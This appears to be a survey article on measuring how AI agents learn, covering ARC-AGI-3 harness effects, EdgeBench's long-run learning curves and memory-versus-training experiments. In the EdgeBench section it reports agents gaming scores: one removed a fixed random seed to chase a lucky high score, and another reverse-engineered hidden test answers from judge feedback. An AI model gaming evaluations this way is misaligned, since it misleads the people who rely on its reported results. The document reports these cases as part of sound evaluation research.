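| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

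With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its notes help explain this efficiency. In one game, it developed a shorthand for coloured mechanisms that change length, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

ARC Prize expected action efficiency to distinguish people from AI even in games that an AI could finish. But frontier models performed in a more all-or-nothing way. Once a model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. If that holds generally, RHAE adds little to a count of completed levels for these models, and the squared ratio matters less than its designers intended.

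### A learning benchmark at its ceiling

The ARC-AGI-3 paper described the benchmark as the only unsaturated test of general agentic intelligence as of March 2026. Astra came within 0.1 points of the maximum less than six months after the benchmark's release, and other developers' models soon followed. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5%.

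The top five models, including the original Astra, score within 2.5 points of each other. This range would be about 1.2 standard errors if each of the 55 games counted as one pass-or-fail result. Partial credit may make the true noise smaller, but the scores are close enough to each other and to the ceiling to meet Akhtar and Reuel's definition of saturation.

A benchmark that measures learning can therefore still saturate. Hidden, unfamiliar games make it hard to score well by memorising answers, but scores can still rise as developers build agents that learn better. Because the score is capped, an agent that used a tenth as many actions as the human baseline on every level would score 100%, the same as one that only matched the baseline.

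Raw action counts may still leave some room to measure improvement. Astra used about half as many actions as the baseline, and ARC Prize could compare such counts with its estimates for a fully informed player. The ordinary score also remains useful for weaker models. In the same list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%.

On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt called Astra's result a "meaningful step change", including in how efficiently the model learns. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules. As in Learn2Play Bench, an agent can therefore trust a rule after seeing it work once or twice, which it often can't do outside a game.

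*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the organisation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The test will require agents to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

### A gap of 37 points between harnesses

Astra's best scores in the two harnesses differ by 37 points. At equal reasoning effort, the difference ranges from 36 to 81 points. The benchmark is saturated only for systems that use the more helpful harness, as later results also show.

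| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Results* doesn't label its scores by harness, but Fable's 97.7% must come from the Provider Adapter, since Faisal gives its Standard score as 81.2%. Fable leads by 11 points in the Standard harness but is third of these four models with the Provider Adapter. A claim that one of these models learns new environments better than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

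OpenAI had already investigated the cause in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score puzzled the company. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames would fit. By the later levels, an agent could easily have lost the messages that showed the tutorial.

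OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Because OpenAI changed both settings, we can't tell from the overall gain how much each contributed. Astra's results suggest that preserved reasoning isn't the whole explanation. Its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", which should leave little or no hidden reasoning to preserve.

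Comparing the two harnesses is like comparing runs with more and less memory, so the gap partly measures how much Astra benefits from what it keeps. But the gap isn't a gain in the earlier sense, because the Standard harness also preserves notes. A stateless control would delete everything before each level, so the agent would have to rediscover the mechanics.

In response to OpenAI's results, ARC Prize defended the Standard harness, saying that avoiding provider-specific settings keeps the comparison between models fair, The Decoder reported. It also had evidence that specialised harnesses don't generalise. One harness that researchers developed on three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a further one.

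That is a good argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a weaker one against keeping a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's products do for every kind of task. The human testers also remembered their thinking from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter is probably more appropriate for comparing models with people, or for a company choosing a product. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which is better than publishing only one.

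Both the newer model and the harness contributed to the 99.9% score. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, so the newer model accounts for 55 points without the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that 99.9% depends on the harness, but it gives the harness too much credit. Comparing 99.9% directly with 7.8% overstates the model's contribution, because the difference also includes the effect of changing the harness.

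Other teams had already scored at or near 100% on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for Opus 5 in its own agent system in August. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. The 99% came from running Opus 4.8 first, rerunning every game that scored below 80 with Fable 5, and keeping the higher score, which inflates the result. The public games are also easier, so neither figure is comparable to Astra's.

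### Training for this kind of puzzle

Developers have been able to see the format of the games since March, and of three preview games since July 2025. They could have used models to invent and solve thousands of similar games, then trained the models on the successful attempts. High scores might then reflect practice at this type of game more than a general ability to learn.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. In those tests, each task is a grid of numbers that stand for colours. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The prompt didn't mention the colours or the name of the benchmark, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

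The evidence of targeted training is weaker for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and hasn't explained the jump to 30.2%. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. A large general improvement in learning should have shown up there too. This is a reason to suspect targeted training, but it doesn't prove it, since the two benchmarks may test different skills.

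The competition shows how much preparation for the format can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open-source model on one graphics processor without internet access. Its agents tried a few actions at a time and recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, although one selected submission used weights trained by reinforcement learning on records of earlier runs. The winner on the competition's private games scored 72.56%, according to Faisal.

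There is also evidence against the objection. Practice on similar puzzles can't teach an agent the specific rules of a hidden game, and ARC Prize designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled without any new training, so part of the early weakness came from the harness. Astra's scores also rose sharply in Earthborne Rangers, a card game with little resemblance to a coloured grid, though Astra may have found its winning combination by reading the cards.

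Targeted practice probably contributed to some of the scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. A tester could find out how far the improvement extends by giving the same models interactive tasks in an unpublished format and checking whether Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol in a common harness is still as large.

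## Long runs on a single task: learning curves over hours and days

An agent can work out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game in one session, but a large engineering or research problem can occupy it for days. What it learns in the first hours may determine what it can do later. Several 2026 benchmarks therefore keep an agent on one such problem and record how its score changes over time.

The largest of them, *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), comes from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese technology company ByteDance. It ran five models three times on each of 134 tasks, for at least 12 hours per run. Some runs continued to 28 or 72 hours, which brought the total to about 38,000 hours. For tasks with a record of human effort, experts needed an average of 57.2 hours per task. The examples in the table come from the project page, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026).

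| Family | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Gravitational-wave detection |
| Systems and software engineering | 36 | Processor design |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 | Vehicle routing |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | Auditing insurance claims for fraud rings |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | Proving a case of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Games and simulators | 8 | NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game |

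### Two feedback loops

In EdgeBench's inner loop, an agent can run its own tests and simulations any number of times. In the outer loop, it submits its work to a judge, which runs hidden tests in a separate environment and returns a score, error messages or a critique. The agent has to wait between submissions. In one task, the wait is two minutes.

The harness also takes a snapshot of the work at regular intervals and sends it to the judge for scoring. The agent never sees these scores, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions without giving it extra feedback. If the agent tries to finish early, a "stop hook" in the harness prompts it to continue.

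In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the first gravitational-wave signal detected. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours and raised its best total score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 submissions improved that score by 0.1 points or more. The biggest jump came between hours four and five. The judge's scores for the separate parts showed that the agent's estimate of how the two black holes moved was limiting its total score. Over 17 submissions, the agent raised the score for that part from 64.2 to 89.0.

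### The log-sigmoid curve

Single runs like this one move in jumps and plateaus, but the average over all tasks is smooth. Zhu and colleagues plot the best score so far against time and fit the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The curve is called "log-sigmoid" because it is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

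With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of two hours and β = 1, the score at two hours is 60 / 2 = 30, half the ceiling, because t_mid / t is 1. The score is 40 at four hours and 48 at eight, so each doubling of the time adds less. With β = 2, the score would be lower before the midpoint (12 instead of 20 at one hour) and higher after it (48 instead of 40 at four hours).

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Share of the rise after hour 6 |
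|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 26% |

For each of the five models, the curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score over 12 hours (R² ≥ 0.997). The fit is nearly as close for 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks (R² ≥ 0.993). When Zhu and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point.

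These results are less surprising than they look, because an average of 402 runs whose scores can only rise will rise smoothly, and many three-parameter curves can fit it. The forecast was also fairly easy. The models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so a forecast of no further progress would have been wrong by only that much.

The comparison with other curves supports this. Each row gives the typical error in points.

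| Curve | Adjustable parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 3 | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 3 | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 3 | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 3 | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 2 | 0.717 |

The four S-curves differ by at most 0.014 points, and Zhu and colleagues accept that goodness of fit can't decide between them. The log-sigmoid is still a useful summary. *Avalon-M1* (2026) fits it to 784 runs by single agents and teams of agents on 49 of the tasks. The fitted curves cross at about the same time as the measured ones, roughly 0.4 hours into a run.

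### A theory of the curve

Zhu and colleagues prefer the log-sigmoid because they can derive it. They model a task as a network of small achievements, such as a passing test or a proved lemma, where unlocking one makes those connected to it easier to unlock. Let x be the unlocked share of the attainable score. Progress requires both unlocked achievements to build on and locked ones still to gain, so in a well-mixed network its speed is proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is slow at first, fastest when x is one half, and slow again near the maximum score.

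The logarithm comes from the cost of searching. If every step up in difficulty means ten times as much to search through, an agent that works at a steady pace needs ten times as long for each step. The difficulty it has reached then grows with the logarithm of time. Together, the two assumptions give

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

and the solution of this equation is the log-sigmoid curve, with x = S / S_max.

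The derivation applies only to the average over many tasks with similar midpoints and speeds, and NetHack and a machine-checked proof are unlikely to have nearly the same midpoint. Zhu and colleagues list several ways the derivation can fail, including bottlenecks that block all the work that depends on them and tasks that depend on a few large achievements. Nobody has observed the networks, but the theory does make a testable prediction. Progress should be fastest at half the ceiling, whereas the Gompertz curve puts that point at about 37%.

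### How scores rise without learning

A best-so-far score can't fall, and retries alone will raise it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 65% of the time.

Independent attempts can even produce the log-sigmoid curve exactly. Suppose each attempt gets a random score, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. The expected best of k attempts is

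100k / (k + 1) = 100 / (1 + 1/k)

which is 50 after one attempt, 75 after three and 91 after ten. This is a log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100, β = 1 and a midpoint equal to the length of one attempt. It also satisfies the equation from the network theory, although nothing in this example unlocks anything else.

The same formula appears with pass-or-fail tasks. If the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, the average share solved after k independent attempts is k / (k + 1). Zhu and colleagues expect repeated attempts to produce a Weibull curve, so they count its slightly worse fit as evidence against repeated attempts as the explanation. Their argument works for one task with a fixed chance of success, but not for an average over tasks of different difficulty.

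*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two explanations, learning and repeated attempts, on EdgeBench's data. It used the scores at two and four hours for 252 task-model pairs to predict later scores, once with a log-sigmoid and once with a curve for repeated attempts. At 12 hours, the median error was 10.9% for the log-sigmoid and 10.7% for repeated attempts, so the shape of the curve gives no reason to prefer learning as the explanation.

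Repeated attempts alone can account for much of a measured learning curve. When Bai and colleagues had an agent retry tasks without memory in AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the share of tasks solved rose from 56.7% to 74.6% over six attempts. With its earlier lessons available, the agent reached 76.1% by the third attempt and then stopped improving, so memory sped up the gains but raised the final score by only 1.5 percentage points.

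An agent can also exploit the rule that only its best score counts. While testing an early version of the NetHack task, Zhu and colleagues saw an agent remove the fixed random seed from its program because more variable results gave it a better chance of one high score. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, and its average was 484.

Epoch AI's flat scores on EBR-bench, published in the same month as these rising curves, avoid the problem because only the final playthroughs count.

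### Continuous runs and restarts

Zhu and colleagues tested for this problem by running Claude Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts from scratch, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

The study's most important result is that continuous work scored 6.9 points higher than runs without memory. This comparison is stricter than an ordinary measure of gain because the runs without memory get six tries. Continuous work therefore did better than luck alone could explain, at least for this model on these tasks.

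But learning may not explain all of the difference, because a continuous run preserves finished work as well as what the agent has learned. Some EdgeBench tasks require thousands of lines of code, and an agent that needs five hours to write them will do badly in any two-hour attempt, whether or not it learns along the way.

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao et al., 2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation. In this benchmark, agents try to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. On six tasks, the paper compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

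| Kind of task | Best of four short runs, as a share of the long run's performance |
|---|---|
| A single computation | 102.6% |
| One component of a larger program | 96.9% |
| A complete system | 77.3% |

Short runs were good enough for small jobs but much worse than long runs for large ones. The better choice also depended on the model, since Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. Each model had only one long run per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

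*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of recorded runs, from two benchmarks of research and software engineering called AutoLab and FrontierSWE, to calculate what would have happened if the harness had replaced a working run with a new one. Replacing it after 10% of the allowed time would have lowered the score by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, even when a run had gone 30% of its time without improving, continuing it led to a score 6.2 points higher than replacing it. What an agent accumulates during a run is evidently valuable, whether it consists of lessons or half-finished work.

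Another EdgeBench experiment helps show where that value lies. In the Ralph loop, the harness starts a new conversation at least every two hours but keeps the files, including a progress report with the judge's feedback. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the loop and 42.6 in a continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 without it. Average scores did not fall when the conversation was restarted, so most of what the agents needed was probably in the files. A useful further test would keep the code and delete the notes, or the reverse.

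Zhu and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks, with limits of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) before compaction. With the longer context, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12. The advantage appeared early and shrank slightly, but it should have grown as the history got longer if the main benefit were preserving accumulated experience.

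There is also evidence that learning fades during a long run. *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon* (Mang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a two-week programming contest from 2022 that had no known best solution, and compared runs by how often one beats another. If attempts are independent, a run with k₁ attempts beats a run with k₂ attempts with probability k₁ / (k₁ + k₂), so a run given twice as much time should beat the shorter one two times in three.

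Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 improved quickly in the first few hours, but by the end of 24 hours, extra time was bringing them fewer wins than independent attempts would have. The top human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days, faster than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The study covers one problem with five runs per agent, and its human sample comes from the final standings, which favours people who improved late. Even so, an agent that beats restarts over 12 hours may still get stuck later.

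### Does learning speed double every three months?

Zhu and colleagues also compared models released between September 2025 and May 2026. To reduce the effect of prior knowledge, they chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.87 on average. They defined learning speed as the average number of points a model gains in two hours. This speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September and GPT-5.5 in April. A trend line through the two best models at each date shows learning speed doubling roughly every three months. In its announcement, ByteDance Seed limits the claim to the most advanced models of the time.

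Starting from similar scores, newer models improved much more in two hours than older ones did. A larger share of their submissions set new best scores, so the gain did not come only from trying more often. The number of submissions rose in some model families but not in others.

"Learning speed" also reflects the skill a model starts with. Models with the same first score can differ in ability, especially when all the scores are close to zero. A skilled programmer and a weak one may both begin with a rough draft worth seven points, and two hours later the skilled one will have written the better program even if neither learned anything. A larger share of the skilled programmer's submissions would also be useful. Separating learning from skill would require the restart comparison for every model on the trend line, and Zhu and colleagues report it only for Opus 4.8.

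The trend also can't last on this scale. If GPT-5.5 reached the same two-hour score on these 18 tasks as on the whole benchmark, 36.8, it gained about 30 points. The most any model could gain is about 93, so the gain could double fewer than two more times. On the same assumption, an eightfold rise means GPT-5-Codex gained only about four points, and an error of one point in that gain would change the rise to anywhere between sixfold and elevenfold. The conclusion that models improved rapidly is much safer than the figure of three months.

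### Rankings that depend on the time allowed

Two hours is also an arbitrary place to stop. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026) gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 problems in machine-learning research, such as making a language model run faster on ordinary processors. It converts each result to a reward between 0 and 1, where a trivial solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution typically gets 0.5. An agent's score is its average reward over the run, weighted by time:

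AUARC = (r₁Δt₁ + r₂Δt₂ + … + rₙΔtₙ) / T

Here rᵢ is the reward the agent holds during interval i, Δtᵢ is the length of that interval and T is the total time. AUARC stands for "area under the AutoResearch curve".

Suppose two agents both start with a score of 0.2. One jumps to 0.5 after two hours, the other jumps to 0.6 after six hours, and neither changes after that. The slower agent has the better solution from hour 6 onwards, but its average score since the start is still lower at hour 12 (0.40 against 0.45). The two averages are equal at hour 18, and by hour 24 the slower agent's is higher (0.50 against 0.475).

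Similarly, GPT-6 Astra had better solutions than Claude Fable 5.1 for about the first three hours, and then Fable overtook it. Fable's average over time didn't pass Astra's until around hour 22, and then only narrowly, so a 12-hour test scored on that average would have put Astra first. In *Infrathon*, Hu and colleagues found that Astra led after a quarter of the time and Opus 5.5 led from the halfway point.

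AUARC rewards a fast start as well as improvement, so it isn't a measure of learning by itself.

An agent may also use less time than it is allowed. AutoLab has no stop hook, so agents can end their runs early, and Zheng and colleagues found that they chose to do so in 66% of runs. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after 21% of the allowed time. Of seven models, GPT-5.5 ranked seventh and Gemini sixth by improvement per hour allowed, but GPT-5.5 ranked second and Gemini first by improvement per hour worked. The second measure favors models that stop early, because the early hours are the most productive. But when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period, Gemini still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third.

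### Visible progress and hidden tests

A long run gives an agent many chances to fit its solution to the particular tests it sees. In an early version of an EdgeBench task on fluid flow, the judge reported the size of each error. One agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from those errors and put them in a table. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission based on physics scored 0.165. Zhu and colleagues revised or removed the tasks in which they found such problems, but agents still try to raise the scores they get from the judge's tests.

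AutoResearchExam uses separate data for feedback and for ranking. After each submission, the agent sees its score on validation data. Whenever that score reaches a new best, the harness also runs the solution on a hidden test, and the agent never sees the result. The hidden score can fall even as the best validation score rises if the agent has fitted its solution too closely to the validation data, as happened to Fable 5.1 on the language-model task. Bespoke Labs ranks agents by the hidden score, so a better validation score improves an agent's rank only if the hidden score improves too.

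Submitting more often didn't seem to help. Across the models, the number of submissions had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the hidden-test score. If lucky attempts explained the scores, we would expect a positive correlation.

The clearest sign that long runs produce knowledge comes from a smaller experiment. Bespoke Labs condensed the findings from a set of runs into one sentence per task and gave a model that sentence at the start of a short, 200-turn run. The table shows the average hidden-test reward on 22 tasks.

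| Model | Short run | Short run with the hint | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.441 | 0.547 | 0.592 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.403 | 0.447 | 0.449 |

With a one-sentence hint, a short run achieved about 70% of the full run's improvement for Opus 5 and nearly all of it for Muse Spark 1.3. Accumulated code can't explain this, because the short run started without any. The hint drew on several runs, so it may have been better than what a single agent would have written for itself, and some of its ideas may have come from lucky attempts. But however an agent finds a useful idea, a later run can use it without repeating the search.

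## Experiments comparing context, memory and weight updates

The hint in that experiment was a note, which is one way to carry experience from one task to the next. An agent can also keep a complete record of its work, or training can change its weights. Several recent studies compare these methods, and the simplest has often done surprisingly well.

### Six ways to keep experience

The most direct method is to put the full history of earlier tasks into the context, but this loses whole tasks once the context is full. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave an agent room for 75,776 tokens of history and dropped the oldest records first. By the last of 22 software repairs, only about six of the 21 earlier tasks still fitted.

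Written notes take less space, but they lose most of the evidence behind their conclusions. In one case from *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent read 21 notes before it built a forecasting model for energy data. The agent reused a method recommended in some notes that closely matched the new task. Its forecasting error was 0.588, higher than the 0.538 of an agent without notes.

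A harness can also store many records and retrieve only those that resemble the current task. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, ExpRAG, which shows the agent its answers to similar earlier tasks and whether they were right. ExpRAG misses useful records that don't look similar to the current task.

Other harnesses distil experience into rules, playbooks or step-by-step procedures, which can leave out the conditions in which they worked. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found a stored procedure that led an agent in WebShop to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything. When they deleted the procedure, the agent's success rate rose.

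A reusable skill turns the procedure into a program, which can hide the procedure's assumptions. Froger and colleagues saw an agent reuse a script that included a limit of 130 contacts but didn't record the circumstances in which 130 had seemed enough.

Finally, training can change the weights. Mirtaheri's group trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's own. Training leaves no record of individual lessons that anyone can read, correct or delete. It can also damage abilities the model already had. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "catastrophic forgetting" and describes it as the central obstacle in classical research on continual learning.

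### Context, weights or both

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared context with weight updates under a single procedure. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 109 tasks in four "worlds". The tasks in each world share one environment:

- 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library
- 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps
- 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory
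- 44 faulty queries to a financial database

The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each task, and the environment graded them. The harness then updated the context, the weights or both, and the agent practised on the same task for at least one more round. Only the first round counted towards the score.

The researchers tested five context settings. One had no history, and the other four combined two choices about what the history contained. When the history was full, the harness either dropped the oldest records or stopped adding new ones. It kept either the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, or at most one successful attempt per task.

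They combined each of these with three weight settings. The first kept the weights frozen. The second used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average for its round. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the round. The third used SDPO, which gives a copy of the model a successful attempt or the grader's feedback, then trains the original to make predictions closer to the copy's.

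One of the 15 combinations is the stateless baseline, which leaves 14 ways of learning. The table shows success rates averaged over five task orders. In combinations where the agent had a history, the history contained only successes and stopped growing when full.

| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
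| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| History | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| History and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| History and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

History alone gave a much larger gain than either kind of training alone. The combination of history and GRPO had the highest mean, but its lead over history alone is uncertain. Across the five task orders, adding GRPO to history changed the mean by −0.6, +2.5, +0.4, +6.7 and +2.3 points, an average gain of 2.3 points, or about 1.8 standard errors. Single runs in two larger worlds also showed gains of 6.4 and 4.3 points.

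GRPO helps more clearly when the history includes failures. In that setting, it raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved results in every world and task order. But keeping only successes in the history raised the mean to 49.4% without any training, so some of GRPO's benefit may come from making up for a poorly chosen history.

The best method also depended on the world. In AppWorld, history alone did best, and the agent almost stopped looking up how the apps worked. The 21 AppWorld tasks come from seven templates with three variants each, so the history often contained a near-copy of the current task. On the database, GRPO alone did about as well as history alone, and the two together did better than either.

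Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that history saves the agent from rediscovering its environment but also encourages it to skip checks. With history, the agent increasingly submitted database repairs without running a query first, and adding GRPO reversed this. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to divide a $119 electricity bill among four people. With history alone, it requested $31.25 from each roommate in one attempt. With both history and GRPO, it calculated the correct $29.75 in one attempt and read the requests back before finishing. Adding GRPO raised the number of successful attempts from 10 of 16 to all 16.

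This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers didn't test a version that forced or prevented the checks. The comparison also covers only one small model, and GRPO learned from 32 graded attempts per task, which an agent at work would rarely get.

After one set of runs, the researchers removed either the history or the adapter from the finished agents and retested them on the same tasks. One xarray agent solved 43.8% of the tasks with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the history. Some of what it had learned was therefore in the weights, but the adapter worked best with the history it was trained with.

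### Testing before teaching

Prequential evaluation scores each task before the system learns from it. Mirtaheri's group traces the method to a 1984 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. The tester measures pⱼ, the success rate on task j, while the system has only what it kept from the first j − 1 tasks. The system then updates its weights or stored state with the experience from task j.

The final score is the average of p₁ to p_N. Feedback on a task can't affect that task's score, because it arrives after the score is fixed.

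An agent that can only memorise answers would score 100% if it were taught 20 tasks and then tested on the same 20. In a prequential test of 20 unrelated tasks, its memory wouldn't help, so it would score the same as in a stateless run. A prequential test also doesn't need a separate set of test tasks.

The method doesn't prevent an agent from benefiting from near-copies, as in AppWorld. Its score is also an average over the whole run, so measuring learning still requires a stateless run.

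*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to individual rules. Its harness, StepLearn, writes a rule, such as "check every requirement before choosing a product", as soon as something informative happens. Each rule includes a prediction of what should follow. The agent can use the rule immediately, but only until the current episode ends.

To become permanent, the rule has to predict events correctly in later episodes. The harness hides the rule from the agent during this trial and records each prediction before the agent acts. The episodes that produced the rule don't count as evidence, and each later episode counts at most once. StepLearn keeps the rule if enough episodes support it and its share of correct predictions is high enough. A rule that predicts something that would have happened anyway could still pass.

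Zhao's group tested StepLearn on 155 WebArena tasks and 134 AlfWorld tasks, with five episodes per task. With GPT-5-mini, it succeeded in 59.9% of WebArena episodes and 84.0% of AlfWorld episodes, compared with 45.8% and 40.8% for an agent that received its interaction history. Four of the five episodes repeat a task on which the agent has already had feedback, so these averages aren't strictly prequential. But they report that StepLearn was already ahead on the first attempt in most settings.

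### Evo-Memory's streams

Evo-Memory, by Wei and colleagues, turns ten existing datasets into streams of tasks. The agent searches its memory for each task and, here too, answers before it receives feedback and updates the memory. The current version, from May 2026, compares more than ten memory methods using Gemini 2.5 and older Claude models. The table shows average success in four interactive environments, including AlfWorld and ScienceWorld.

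| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27% | 24% |
| History | 30% | 49% |
| Agent Workflow Memory (distilled procedures) | 30% | 49% |
| ReAct (reasoning before acting) | 32% | 57% |
| ExpRAG (similar past tasks) | 46% | 63% |
| ReMem (reasoning and memory editing) | 50% | 78% |

Distilled procedures did no better than history, while retrieving similar tasks helped both models. ReMem, which lets the agent reorganise its memory while it works, did best. ReMem also reasons before acting, as ReAct does, so memory alone doesn't explain its 29-point lead over history with Claude. Its lead over ReAct was 21 points.

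Gains were much smaller on single questions. Claude's average rose from 54% to 59% with ExpRAG and to 58% with ReMem. ReMem's gains over the history baseline were larger in datasets with more similar tasks (correlations of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude), as we would expect if the agents were reusing experience.

Storing failed attempts in memory could do a lot of harm. With Gemini in AlfWorld, adding them cut ExpRAG's success rate from 59% to 25% and ReMem's from 66% to 57%. But in Mirtaheri's xarray tasks, the history that worked best without training included failed attempts.

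### Why raw histories often win

In Continual Learning Bench, no dedicated memory system clearly beat using the full history. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with one model in Learn2Play Bench, which they attribute to summaries that can record an early misunderstanding as a rule and omit the evidence against it.

Suppose an agent sees two events that favour explanation A and writes down "A". Each of the next three tasks produces one event that favours B. An agent with the full record can see that the evidence is now three to two for B. An agent with only the note compares an established rule with one contrary event at a time, so it may dismiss each event as an exception and never switch to B.

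Zhang and colleagues tested how updating memory affects performance on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set. The model then updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. By the tenth pass through the set, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote notes on the whole set at once, it still solved all 19.

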